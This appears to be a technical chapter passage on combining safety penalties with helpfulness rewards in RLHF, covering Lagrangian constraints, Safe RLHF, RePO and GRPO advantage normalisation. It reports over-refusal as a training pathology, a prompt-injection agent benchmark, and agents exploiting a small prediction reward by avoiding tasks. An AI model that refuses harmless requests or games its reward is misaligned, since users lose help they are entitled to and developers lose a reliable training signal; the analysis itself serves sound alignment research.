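Developers often penalise several things at once. A reward might subtract points for dangerous content, missing medical disclaimers, a judgemental tone and excessive length, each with its own weight. Training optimises the policy against the total penalty, which can be large even if every weight is modest.

In the earlier three-response example, a large and accurate penalty has already removed the harmful answer. The safe partial answer has a reward of 1 and the refusal has −1. If one extra check subtracts a point from the safe answer's reward, the best policy refuses 20% of the time. Two such checks raise this to 40%, and three to 64%. A developer who tested each check alone would see a refusal rate of 20% every time and might accept all three.

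False alarms add up similarly. If five checks each wrongly flag 5% of safe answers, and their errors are independent, about 23% of safe answers lose points to at least one check. If the checks tend to make the same error, such as flagging the word "kill", fewer safe answers lose points but each loses more. A short refusal contains little that most checks would flag, so extra penalties tend to widen its advantage.

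One alternative to adding up penalties is a gate that gives the same fixed score for any failed check. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025), a preprint about training a model to write social media posts, outlines a reward of this type, with checks for copying, repetition and lack of variety. The gate stops penalties from accumulating, but a post that narrowly fails one check scores the same as one that fails them all, and every additional check still adds false alarms. For safety penalties, a developer can instead cap the total deduction below the difference in reward between a good answer and a refusal on harmless prompts. The cap would have to exclude the penalty for seriously harmful content, which may need to be larger than that difference.

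## Letting training adjust the weight

With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on unsafe output instead of guessing the penalty weight, and training adjusts the weight until unsafe output falls to that limit. The weight still multiplies the safety scorer's output, so the scorer's mistakes still affect the penalty.

### How the multiplier moves

The constrained problem is to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below a limit $d$:

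$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

The usual method forms the Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big)$$

Training looks for the policy that makes $L$ as large as possible and the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that makes it as small as possible. It does this by alternating two updates. The policy first trains for one or more steps on $r - \lambda c$, just as it would with a fixed weight. The multiplier then moves in proportion to the excess cost:

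$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

Take the earlier prompt with three possible responses, $\beta = 1$ and an accurate scorer that gives the harmful answer 1 and the others 0. Let $d = 0.1$, so at most 10% of responses may be harmful, and let $\alpha = 3$. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and the policy reaches its optimum before each update. The first three updates are as follows.

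| Multiplier | Harmful answer | Safe partial answer | Refusal | Excess cost | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 17.8% | 1.6% | 0.706 | 2.12 |
| 2.12 | 33.3% | 61.2% | 5.5% | 0.233 | 2.82 |
| 2.82 | 19.9% | 73.5% | 6.6% | 0.099 | 3.11 |

The steps shrink as the policy approaches the limit. The multiplier eventually settles at about 3.62, where the policy gives the harmful answer 10% of the time and refuses 7% of the time.

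Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show why this search works when the objective has a KL term. As $\lambda$ rises, the best policy's average cost changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{d\lambda} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(c)\big]$$

Variance is never negative, so raising the multiplier never raises the average cost. The argument requires at least one policy with an average cost strictly below the limit, and a policy that always refuses normally meets this requirement.

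The limit applies to the scorer's cost estimate, which can be wrong. Suppose the scorer also flags the safe partial answer, so that only refusals have a cost of 0. The policy then has to refuse 90% of the time to meet the limit, which takes a multiplier of about 6.3. It gives the harmful answer 8% of the time and the safe one 2%. With the same faulty scorer and a fixed weight of 4, the best policy refused 47% of the time. An adjustable weight can therefore make false alarms more damaging, because it keeps rising until flagged answers are rare enough to meet the limit.

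### Safe RLHF and its seven fixed weights

*Safe RLHF* brought this method to language models in 2023. Its annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They also compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

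The cost model produces a signed score, positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_w) - c(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(y_l)\big)$$

The first term trains the cost model to rank responses. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. This fixes the zero point, which makes a limit on the average cost meaningful.

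The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier above zero, and estimated the cost from a moving average over recent training.

They also divide the combined reward by $1+\lambda$ and put half of the KL charge in the reward and half in the cost. When we combine these terms, and leave out a supervised loss that the researchers add, the best policy becomes

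$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,(r - \lambda c)}{\beta(1+\lambda)}\right)$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 9 multiplies the influence of the cost by 1.8 and divides the influence of the preference reward by 5, so a large multiplier in this design works mainly by reducing the weight on helpfulness.

Training ran for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's first LLaMA model. In each round the researchers labelled new responses, retrained both scorers and ran PPO. From the second round they added prompts that had successfully attacked the model, and they lowered the limit on the average cost from 0 to −3. Annotators labelled 53.1% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Elo ratings based on human judgements rose by 364 points for helpfulness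 and 238 for harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The new data in each round must have contributed, so these gains do not isolate the multiplier's effect.

The better test of the multiplier is a comparison with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier.

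This shows that the multiplier beat a coarse search over fixed weights, but an untested fixed weight might do as well. In theory, the best policy under the constraint is also the best policy for a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier. The advantage must therefore have another source, perhaps a final weight between those tested, or the changes in weight during training, which affect which responses the policy samples. The KL term may also have differed. The paper's fixed-weight formula is $r - \lambda c$ without the division by $1+\lambda$, and if the experiments followed it, then at a weight of 100 the KL penalty was much weaker relative to the reward.

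All seven runs used one model and one pair of scorers. A range of weights that suits Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers about half the time, may not suit a model that already refuses most harmful requests. The test prompts also came largely from harm categories and attacks, so the win rates do not measure how often a policy refuses harmless requests.

Later work has used the method on other small models, with mixed results. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues compared *Safe RLHF* with direct training on preferences and with methods that choose among a frozen model's outputs, and found that it gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety on Llama-3.2-3B. But in Pandit and colleagues' tests, the fixed rectified penalty gave safer results than an adjustable multiplier.

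### Lag and oscillation

The trace above assumed that the policy reaches its optimum before the multiplier moves. In practice the policy takes only a few steps between multiplier updates, so each update is based on a policy that hasn't fully adjusted to the previous one. If the policy in the three-response example responds one round late, the multiplier passes 3.62 and peaks at about 4.9. It then falls slowly. Even an average cost of zero is only 0.1 below the limit, so the multiplier can fall by at most 0.3 per round, although it can rise by up to 2.7. If the scorer makes mistakes, the policy may learn unnecessary refusals during that time.

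Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple problem to show that the oscillation need not die out. One player chooses $u$ to maximise $uv$ and the other chooses $v$ to minimise it, with the solution at $u = v = 0$. If both move at the same time with step size $\alpha$,

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \alpha u$$

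Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the pair takes about 63 steps to circle the solution once, and by then the distance has grown from 1 to 1.37. The average of the points visited is only 0.06 from the solution.

Several guarantees for this kind of training apply only to an average over the versions of the policy produced during training. For a language model, using that average would mean saving every version and picking one at random for each conversation. If half the versions have an average cost of 0 and the other half 0.2, the mixture meets a limit of 0.1, but half the versions exceed it. Developers normally release one version, usually the last, and it may be one that exceeds the limit.

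The toy problem exaggerates the danger because it has no KL term to damp the movement. Li and colleagues argue that this term helps only with the policy, because the Lagrangian is still linear in the multiplier, and that standard methods therefore still have no general guarantee for the final version of the model.

There is also direct evidence of violations during training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with a multiplier method, and 43.5% of the intermediate policies broke the safety limit. The algorithm estimated its updates from simulated human judgements and trained only eight parameters, so the figure may not apply to PPO.

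Developers can reduce the lag by training the policy almost to its optimum before each change in the multiplier, but this takes much more computation. They can also start from a model that is already closer to the solution. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an adaptive version that begins from a model trained with the multiplier fixed at 2.

Another option is to calculate the multiplier $\lambda$ in advance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues sample several responses per prompt from the reference model, score them, and use the formula for the best policy to estimate its average cost at any $\lambda$. They then find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range, which gave 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. They tested this value by choosing the response with the highest $r - \lambda c$ from several samples. With smaller values of $\lambda$, the responses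 exceeded the cost limit, and with larger ones they met it but were less helpful. They did not train a policy with the calculated multiplier. Their error bound also grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, so it guarantees little at the very small values of $\beta$ that some developers use.

Li and colleagues keep the alternating updates but add a prediction to each. The policy and multiplier first take a provisional step, then return to where they were and take the real step using each other's provisional values. In the toy problem, 63 of these steps reduce the distance from 1 to about 0.73. The researchers prove that the last version of the policy converges to the best one if the rewards are bounded, some policy stays strictly within the limits, and the reference model gives every response some minimum probability. This proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses.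 For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the best policy, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

### Safety compensation

Even a multiplier that settles perfectly enforces the cost limit only on average. Suppose the policy's responses to two prompts have costs of −3 and +2. Their average is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo et al., 2024) calls this safety compensation, because the very safe response makes up for the harmful one.

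Signed costs also create an incentive to refuse. Suppose a harmless prompt has a helpful answer with a cost of −3 and a refusal with a cost of −8. Both are safe, but with a multiplier of 1, the cost term gives the refusal 5 more points than the answer. The refusal's lower cost can also offset harmful answers elsewhere, so a model can meet the limit while being too cautious on some prompts and unsafe on others.

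Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each response's cost with $\max(c, 0)$ before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r - \lambda\max(c,0)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Setting each negative cost to 0 changes −3 and +2 to 0 and 2, so the average violation is 1 and the safe response no longer offsets the harmful one. The −3 and −8 on the harmless prompt both become 0, so the refusal loses its 5-point bonus. Pandit and colleagues' penalty applies this step only to the batch average, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones within a batch.

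RePO splits each training batch into safe and unsafe responses by the sign of the cost. It updates on safe responses using the preference reward alone, and on unsafe ones using both the reward and the cost. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises by the step size times the average violation. In the example, a step size of 0.1 raises it by 0.1. Because $\lambda$ never falls, it isn't a true Lagrange multiplier. Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

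The first experiment tested compensation directly, on a set of prompts for which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Over five runs, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training with *Safe RLHF*, compared with a few with RePO.

The main comparison also includes SACPO, which trains directly on preference comparisons for helpfulness and safety in turn. The helpfulness column shows the change in average preference reward from the starting model.

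| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | *Safe RLHF* | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | *Safe RLHF* | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
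| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method on both models, and its helpfulness score rose slightly while that of *Safe RLHF* fell. Unlike *Safe RLHF*, RePO gives no bonus for unnecessarily low costs, which may explain part of this difference. On Llama, SACPO raised helpfulness much more than RePO did, but nearly half its responses were still unsafe according to the cost model.

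RePO trained against the same reward and cost models that produced the first two columns of results, so the policy may have learned their mistakes. GPT-4o, a more independent judge, also ranked RePO first. However, the GPT-4o safety test used 100 prompts from the *Safe RLHF* dataset and 418 others about malicious instructions, hateful speech, controversial topics and physical danger, and the results include no test of over-refusal on harmless prompts.

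An average limit gives some protection against false alarms. If the scorer wrongly assigns a cost of +2 to an answer to a novelist's question about smuggling messages, a policy with an average limit can keep giving that answer as long as its other responses are safe enough. RePO penalises the answer every time the policy gives it, and each time permanently raises $\lambda$, up to the cap. If the scorer keeps flagging safe answers, RePO ends up with the large fixed weight that made false alarms so harmful in the previous section.

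### High-confidence constraints

Training estimates the average cost from a sample, so a policy can appear to meet the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a stricter limit during training and a separate test afterwards.

During training, the multiplier responds to the average cost plus a margin proportional to the costs' standard deviation. This pessimism makes the policy more likely to pass the test. The researchers then score the trained policy's responses to $m$ prompts that they kept out of training. If the costs have mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the test calculates

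$$U = \bar c + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. The algorithm returns the policy only if $U$ is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might fall back on the original model.

For example, suppose the limit is 0, the mean cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 3 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The policy passes with 1,000 held-out responses, where $U$ is about −0.08, but fails with 100, where $U$ is about +0.19.

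The algorithm guarantees that the probability of returning a policy over the limit is at most $\delta$. This guarantee assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. The researchers acknowledge that users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection would break the second assumption. The guarantee also covers only the average, so it allows safety compensation.

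A less obvious problem is that zero has no fixed meaning in the cost model Chittepu and colleagues use. They train it only on comparisons and leave out the two terms that fix the zero point in *Safe RLHF*. The test can therefore certify with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but this doesn't imply that most responses are safe.

The researchers tried the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They repeated training 30 times on the smallest model, with $\delta = 0.1$, and never got a policy over the limit. Thirty successes are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. Every candidate passed the test, so these runs don't show whether the test would catch a bad policy. On Llama-3.2-3B, they tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five, while *Safe RLHF* missed the last two. Each of these results comes from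 a single run.

By GPT-4's judgement, the extra caution did not make the model less helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers for helpfulness 55% of the time and those of *Safe RLHF* 30% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. The comparison doesn't separate harmless prompts from harmful ones, so over-refusal could have increased on the harmless ones without showing up in these figures.

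### Staying within the limit during training

A test at the end of training doesn't prevent violations during it. These violations matter little if the responses only go to a reward model for scoring, but they matter more if people read them or if a developer might release an intermediate version. Chen and colleagues therefore require every policy that runs during training to meet the limit, including the slightly altered policies that their algorithm tries to estimate its next update.

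Their method adds a log barrier to the objective. If $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ the average cost, the policy maximises

$$J_R + \eta\log(d - J_C)$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit $d$. Taking the gradient shows that this is equivalent to subtracting the cost with a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{\eta}{d - J_C}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.2 when the policy is 0.5 below the limit and 10 when it is 0.01 below. The weight therefore grows before the policy breaks the limit, whereas an ordinary multiplier grows afterward. The algorithm also estimates the remaining margin cautiously and limits each update to using at most half of it.

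This method requires a starting policy that already meets the limit by a known margin, so it couldn't have started from Alpaca-7B with the limit of zero used in *Safe RLHF*. It also assumes that human judgements follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry, that small changes to the parameters have bounded effects on the policy, and that near the limit some direction always leads away from it. Chen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every policy stays within the limit with high probability.

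The guarantee requires a very large number of judgements. One term in that number grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the term by 32. This is why the language-model experiment trained only eight parameters, in a small adapter attached to a frozen Qwen2.5-3B. The 256 judges for each question were simulations based on the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. At the stated batch sizes, 300 updates with one safety limit require about 157 million judgements.

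In three runs of the barrier method, no policy broke the limit at any point in training, and the smallest estimated margin was 0.025. Average helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. The multiplier method that Chen and colleagues used for comparison reached 2.94 but repeatedly crossed the limit. Its policies that met the limit still averaged 2.86, so a developer who could check each version and release only a compliant one would probably have got a more helpful model from the multiplier.

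## What the advantage calculation does to the penalty

A penalty weight, whether fixed or adjustable, affects the policy only through the advantages. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A large penalty can lower the average enough that a refusal is encouraged instead of discouraged. It can also raise the standard deviation enough to remove most of the difference in advantage between a refusal and a good safe answer.

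### One group of four responses

Suppose the policy samples four responses to a borderline prompt, such as the question about igniting a pyrogen. Only the first is harmful, and the scorer labels all four correctly, so only the first loses $\lambda$ points. The table gives each response's reward minus the group average, and its advantage after the division.

| Response | Helpfulness | Minus average, $\lambda=1$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | Minus average, $\lambda=10$ | Advantage, $\lambda=10$ |
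|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.9 | −0.40 | −1.26 | −7.15 | −1.73 |
| Good safe answer | 0.7 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 2.65 | 0.64 |
| Weaker safe answer | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 0.59 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.63 | 2.05 | 0.50 |

When the penalty weight rises from 1 to 10, the update makes the refusal more likely instead of less likely. The refusal's advantage goes from 1.90 below that of the good safe answer to only 0.145 below it.

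The change of sign comes from the subtraction, and it is not a flaw in GRPO. Suppose the policy gives each response a probability $\pi_i$ by applying a softmax to adjustable scores $z_i$. The average reward then changes with each score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,\big(r_i - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

This is the true gradient, which involves no sampling or normalisation. At a weight of 10, the average reward is −1.95, so making the refusal more likely raises the average. The same is true at any weight above 1.8 in this example.

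If the three safe responses stay equally likely, the refusal has a positive advantage only until the harmful answer's probability falls below 3.5%. Before then, updates reinforce the refusal, and reinforcing refusals of risky prompts can also make the model refuse harmless prompts that sound similar.

The lead shrinks because the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation. Before the division, the good safe answer leads the refusal by 0.6 at both weights. The standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 4.13, so the lead after division is 13 times smaller. At large weights, the standard deviation is about $0.43\lambda$, so raising the weight from 10 to 100 cuts the lead to 0.014 but leaves the harmful answer's advantage at −1.73. The theorems about penalty thresholds don't cover this effect because they describe the best policy, not the updates that lead to it.

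If the scorer flags no response in a group, the penalty has no effect on that group's advantages, so on harmless prompts the shrinkage occurs only when the scorer wrongly flags a response. Suppose the prompt had been harmless and the scorer had wrongly flagged the 0.9 answer. The numbers would be the same, so the update would strongly discourage the best answer and encourage the refusal almost as much as it encouraged the remaining answers.

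### Gradient clipping and Adam

One remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* because the division amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. In the four-response example, the good safe answer would then keep its lead of 0.6 at every penalty weight. But the harmful answer's advantage would fall from −0.4 to −7.15 as the weight increased, and most training software scales down large gradients before each update, which could also weaken the effect of the good answer's lead.

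Gradient clipping shortens the gradient of the whole batch if its length exceeds a limit, often 1. Suppose the helpfulness differences in a batch contribute a gradient of length 0.5, and a penalty with weight $\lambda$ contributes one of length $\lambda$ at right angles to it. When $\lambda$ is 1, the total length is 1.12, and clipping to a length of 1 reduces the helpfulness part to 0.45. When $\lambda$ is 10, the total length is about 10, and clipping reduces the helpfulness part to 0.05.

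Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, has a similar effect. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and takes a step proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

If every gradient becomes ten times larger, Adam's $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow tenfold, so the step stays almost the same. When a large penalty supplies most of a parameter's gradient, it also largely determines the $\sqrt{v}$ that Adam divides by, so the rest of the gradient contributes less to the step. Parameters that the penalty hardly affects keep their usual steps.

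So the shrinkage can return, and it can affect more prompts. GRPO's division weakens the helpfulness signal only in groups that contain a flagged response. Clipping and Adam use scales that many prompts share, so a few heavily penalised responses can also slow learning on harmless prompts that had no flagged responses. Adam's effect can continue after the penalties stop. If later gradients are small, $\sqrt{v}$ takes about 1,400 steps to halve with a decay rate of 0.999, or 27 steps with 0.95.

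These results follow from the formulas, and their size in a real run would depend on how often the penalty applies. A shared scale has the benefit of preserving how large reward differences are in one group relative to another. GRPO's division removes this information, so a group whose rewards differ by 0.01 gets advantages as large as a group whose rewards differ by 10.

### Normalising each reward separately

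*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the order of the calculation. Its first example has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, which GRPO adds together. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which gives slightly smaller values than those in the table above.) If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the second response now satisfies both goals.

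GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i} - \mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group mean and standard deviation of each reward, and $w$ is its weight. Totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those from totals of 0 and 1. A last step normalises the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

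Liu and colleagues also claim, incorrectly for equal weights, that GDPO keeps a signal when three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. Each score on the second reward is one minus the score on the first, so the normalised values are exact opposites and cancel. This matters for safety because a group could consist of helpful but unsafe answers and safe but unhelpful refusals. The model would learn nothing from such a group under either GRPO or GDPO unless the developer weighted the two goals differently.

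The experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming, not safety. In the tool-use task, one reward checked whether the model called the right tools and the other whether its output had the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct formatting. This is probably because the format reward ranged over 1 point and the tool reward over 6. GRPO's division enlarged the small reward differences in groups where only the format differed.

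Dropping the division doesn't always do such damage. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without it, on a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. Their model won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 48.7% for a model trained with GRPO on quality alone. They also changed the reward, so the result shows only that training without the division can work well.

The mathematics task rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping a response short is easier than solving a competition problem, and with both GRPO and GDPO the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Accuracy then recovered more with GDPO. The smallest model started at 29.8% on AIME and finished at 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

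Lowering the weight on the length reward did little to shift the model's priority away from length. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Conditioning, which gave the length reward only to correct answers, worked better. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2%.

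In safety training, the safety reward may be the easier one to earn, because a refusal can satisfy it. On harmless prompts, a developer could condition this reward on helpfulness, so that only helpful responses earn safety points. On harmful prompts, the same rule would withhold points from proper refusals unless the helpfulness scorer gives credit for explanations and safe alternatives, as OpenAI's does in safe-completion training.

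### What separate normalisation loses

In the four-response example, before its last step, GDPO gives the good safe answer a lead of 2.03 over the refusal at every penalty weight. The last step divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the batch. If one group in ten looks like the example and the others contain no flagged responses, raising the weight from 1 to 10 increases that standard deviation from 0.98 to 3.10. The final lead then falls from 2.07 to 0.65, and the advantages on all the other prompts shrink by the same factor, much as gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient.

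A more serious loss is that GDPO ignores the size of the differences in each reward. Take a harmless prompt with the same four helpfulness scores, and suppose a graded safety scorer gives the three answers 0.99 and the refusal 1.00. If the developer adds the two scores and applies GRPO, the refusal gets an advantage of about −1.52. GDPO scales up the 0.01 difference as if it were a large one, so the three answers get advantages of 0.61, −0.07 and −0.75, and the refusal gets 0.21. The update now encourages the refusal and discourages two good answers. Scorers often rate refusals as slightly safer than helpful answers, so a developer who uses GDPO for safety would do well to treat all scores above a threshold as equal. The safety scores in this group would then be equal and add nothing to the advantages.

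Still, adding rewards before normalising them has its own problem if their scales differ. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on two rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers, one for agreement among the sampled answers and one for the model's confidence. When they added the rewards this way, the confidence reward dominated each token's gradient by roughly a factor of ten. A preference reward with widely spread scores could outweigh a safety score between 0 and 1 in the same way.

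Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, try to keep the developer's weights while removing the effect of scale from the division. GRPO's standard deviation depends on the variances of the rewards and on how they vary together, so a reward with large numbers dominates it. CorrGRPO leaves the numerator alone and replaces the denominator. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the advantage becomes

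$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}}$$

where $r_i$ is the total reward and $\mu$ its average. In the four-response example, helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.68 at any penalty weight, so the denominator is always 0.80 and the good safe answer always leads the refusal by 0.75. The harmful answer's advantage still grows from −0.50 to −8.98, which again leaves the large gradients to clipping and Adam.

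Hu and colleagues prove that, for any one group, the reward gradient has the same direction under CorrGRPO as under GRPO. Neither denominator changes the order or signs of the advantages within a group. The choice between them affects only how much each prompt counts relative to the others in the batch.

The paper's third experiment is closer to safety training. The model is an agent that uses tools to complete a user's task, and the text the tools return contains an attacker's instructions. The model gets 1 point for completing the task and 1 point if the attack fails. If it never uses the tools, it can earn the second point but lose the first, much like a chat model that refuses every request.

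The researchers trained three models in one environment and then tested them in another, Agent Security Bench. When there was no attack, Qwen2.5-7B completed 64.75% of the tasks there before training, 30% after GRPO and 59.75% after CorrGRPO. In the training environment, GRPO had raised task completion without an attack from 38% to 90%, although that test had only 21 tasks. The 7B model may therefore have learned to be cautious in a way that hurt its performance only on unfamiliar tasks. The other two models showed no such loss under either method. Hu and colleagues compared CorrGRPO with GDPO only on programming, where CorrGRPO did better on average at all four model sizes.

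### A small term that takes over

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a tiny reward dominate training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrates this with agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based environment, ALFWorld. An agent gets 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. To help it learn, Wang added a small reward at each step for improving its prediction of what it would observe next:

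$$\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ was 0.1. The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, as in potential-based reward shaping, so the total is at most 0.1 points in either direction, which looks negligible compared with a success reward of 10.

The problem arises in groups where every attempt fails. Let $s_i$ be the prediction term before weighting and $C$ the task reward that all the attempts share. If nothing else varies, the advantage is

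$$\frac{(C + \lambda s_i) - (C + \lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

and $\lambda$ disappears. However small the weight, the division turns the prediction term into a full-strength signal. (GRPO implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so a small enough weight would eventually make a difference.)

The advantages were also larger than four attempts alone would allow, because the software pooled every step of every attempt, up to about 200 samples, before normalising. With four values, an advantage can't exceed about 1.7 in either direction, which is why the harmful answer's advantage in the earlier example was −1.73. With 200 values, the limit is about 14. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in the groups where every attempt failed.

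Every run that combined this reward with the usual division collapsed. The ALFWorld agents learned to stay in predictable situations, so they ended with perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks. Success rates were 0% or 1% at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When Wang removed only the division, success reached 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. Keeping the division but discarding groups where every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Normalising the two rewards separately, as in GDPO, prevented collapse, but the agents still did worse than comparable baselines.

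The preprint has one author and concerns agents rather than safety penalties, and many of its variants ran only once. The collapse occurred only when the agent could exploit the reward. Random rewards with the same variance reduced success to 23.4% but did not produce the same fixed state. The algebra, however, applies to any small term in the reward. If every response to a harmless prompt gets the same helpfulness score, a graded safety penalty determines all the advantages, and a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 10. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore does not reliably protect against a scorer that slightly favours refusals.

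The division enlarged small differences in both the format reward in the tool-use experiment and the prediction reward here. In the tool-use task, the developers wanted the model to learn the small difference. A developer who keeps the division needs every reward term to be trustworthy even when it is the only one that varies.

### Groups that teach nothing about safety

In a group where every response is harmful, each one loses $\lambda$ points, and subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty. If helpfulness is also part of the reward, it alone determines the advantages, and the policy learns to give the most helpful of the harmful answers. For example, four harmful responses with helpfulness scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 have advantages of 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52 at any penalty weight.

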